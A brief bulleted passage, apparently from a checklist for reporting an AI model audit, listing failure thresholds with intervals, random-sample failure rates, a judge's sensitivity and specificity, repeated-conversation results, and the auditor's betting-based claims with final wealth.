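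- the threshold with its interval, the failure probability that defines it, and the estimated guess and lapse rates
- the failure rate in the random sample, with its interval and the source of the conversations, kept apart from the adaptive results
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for this model, and the number of human labels behind them
- the results of the repeated conversations, early and late
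- every claim the auditor bet against, with the final wealth, including those that remained inconclusive
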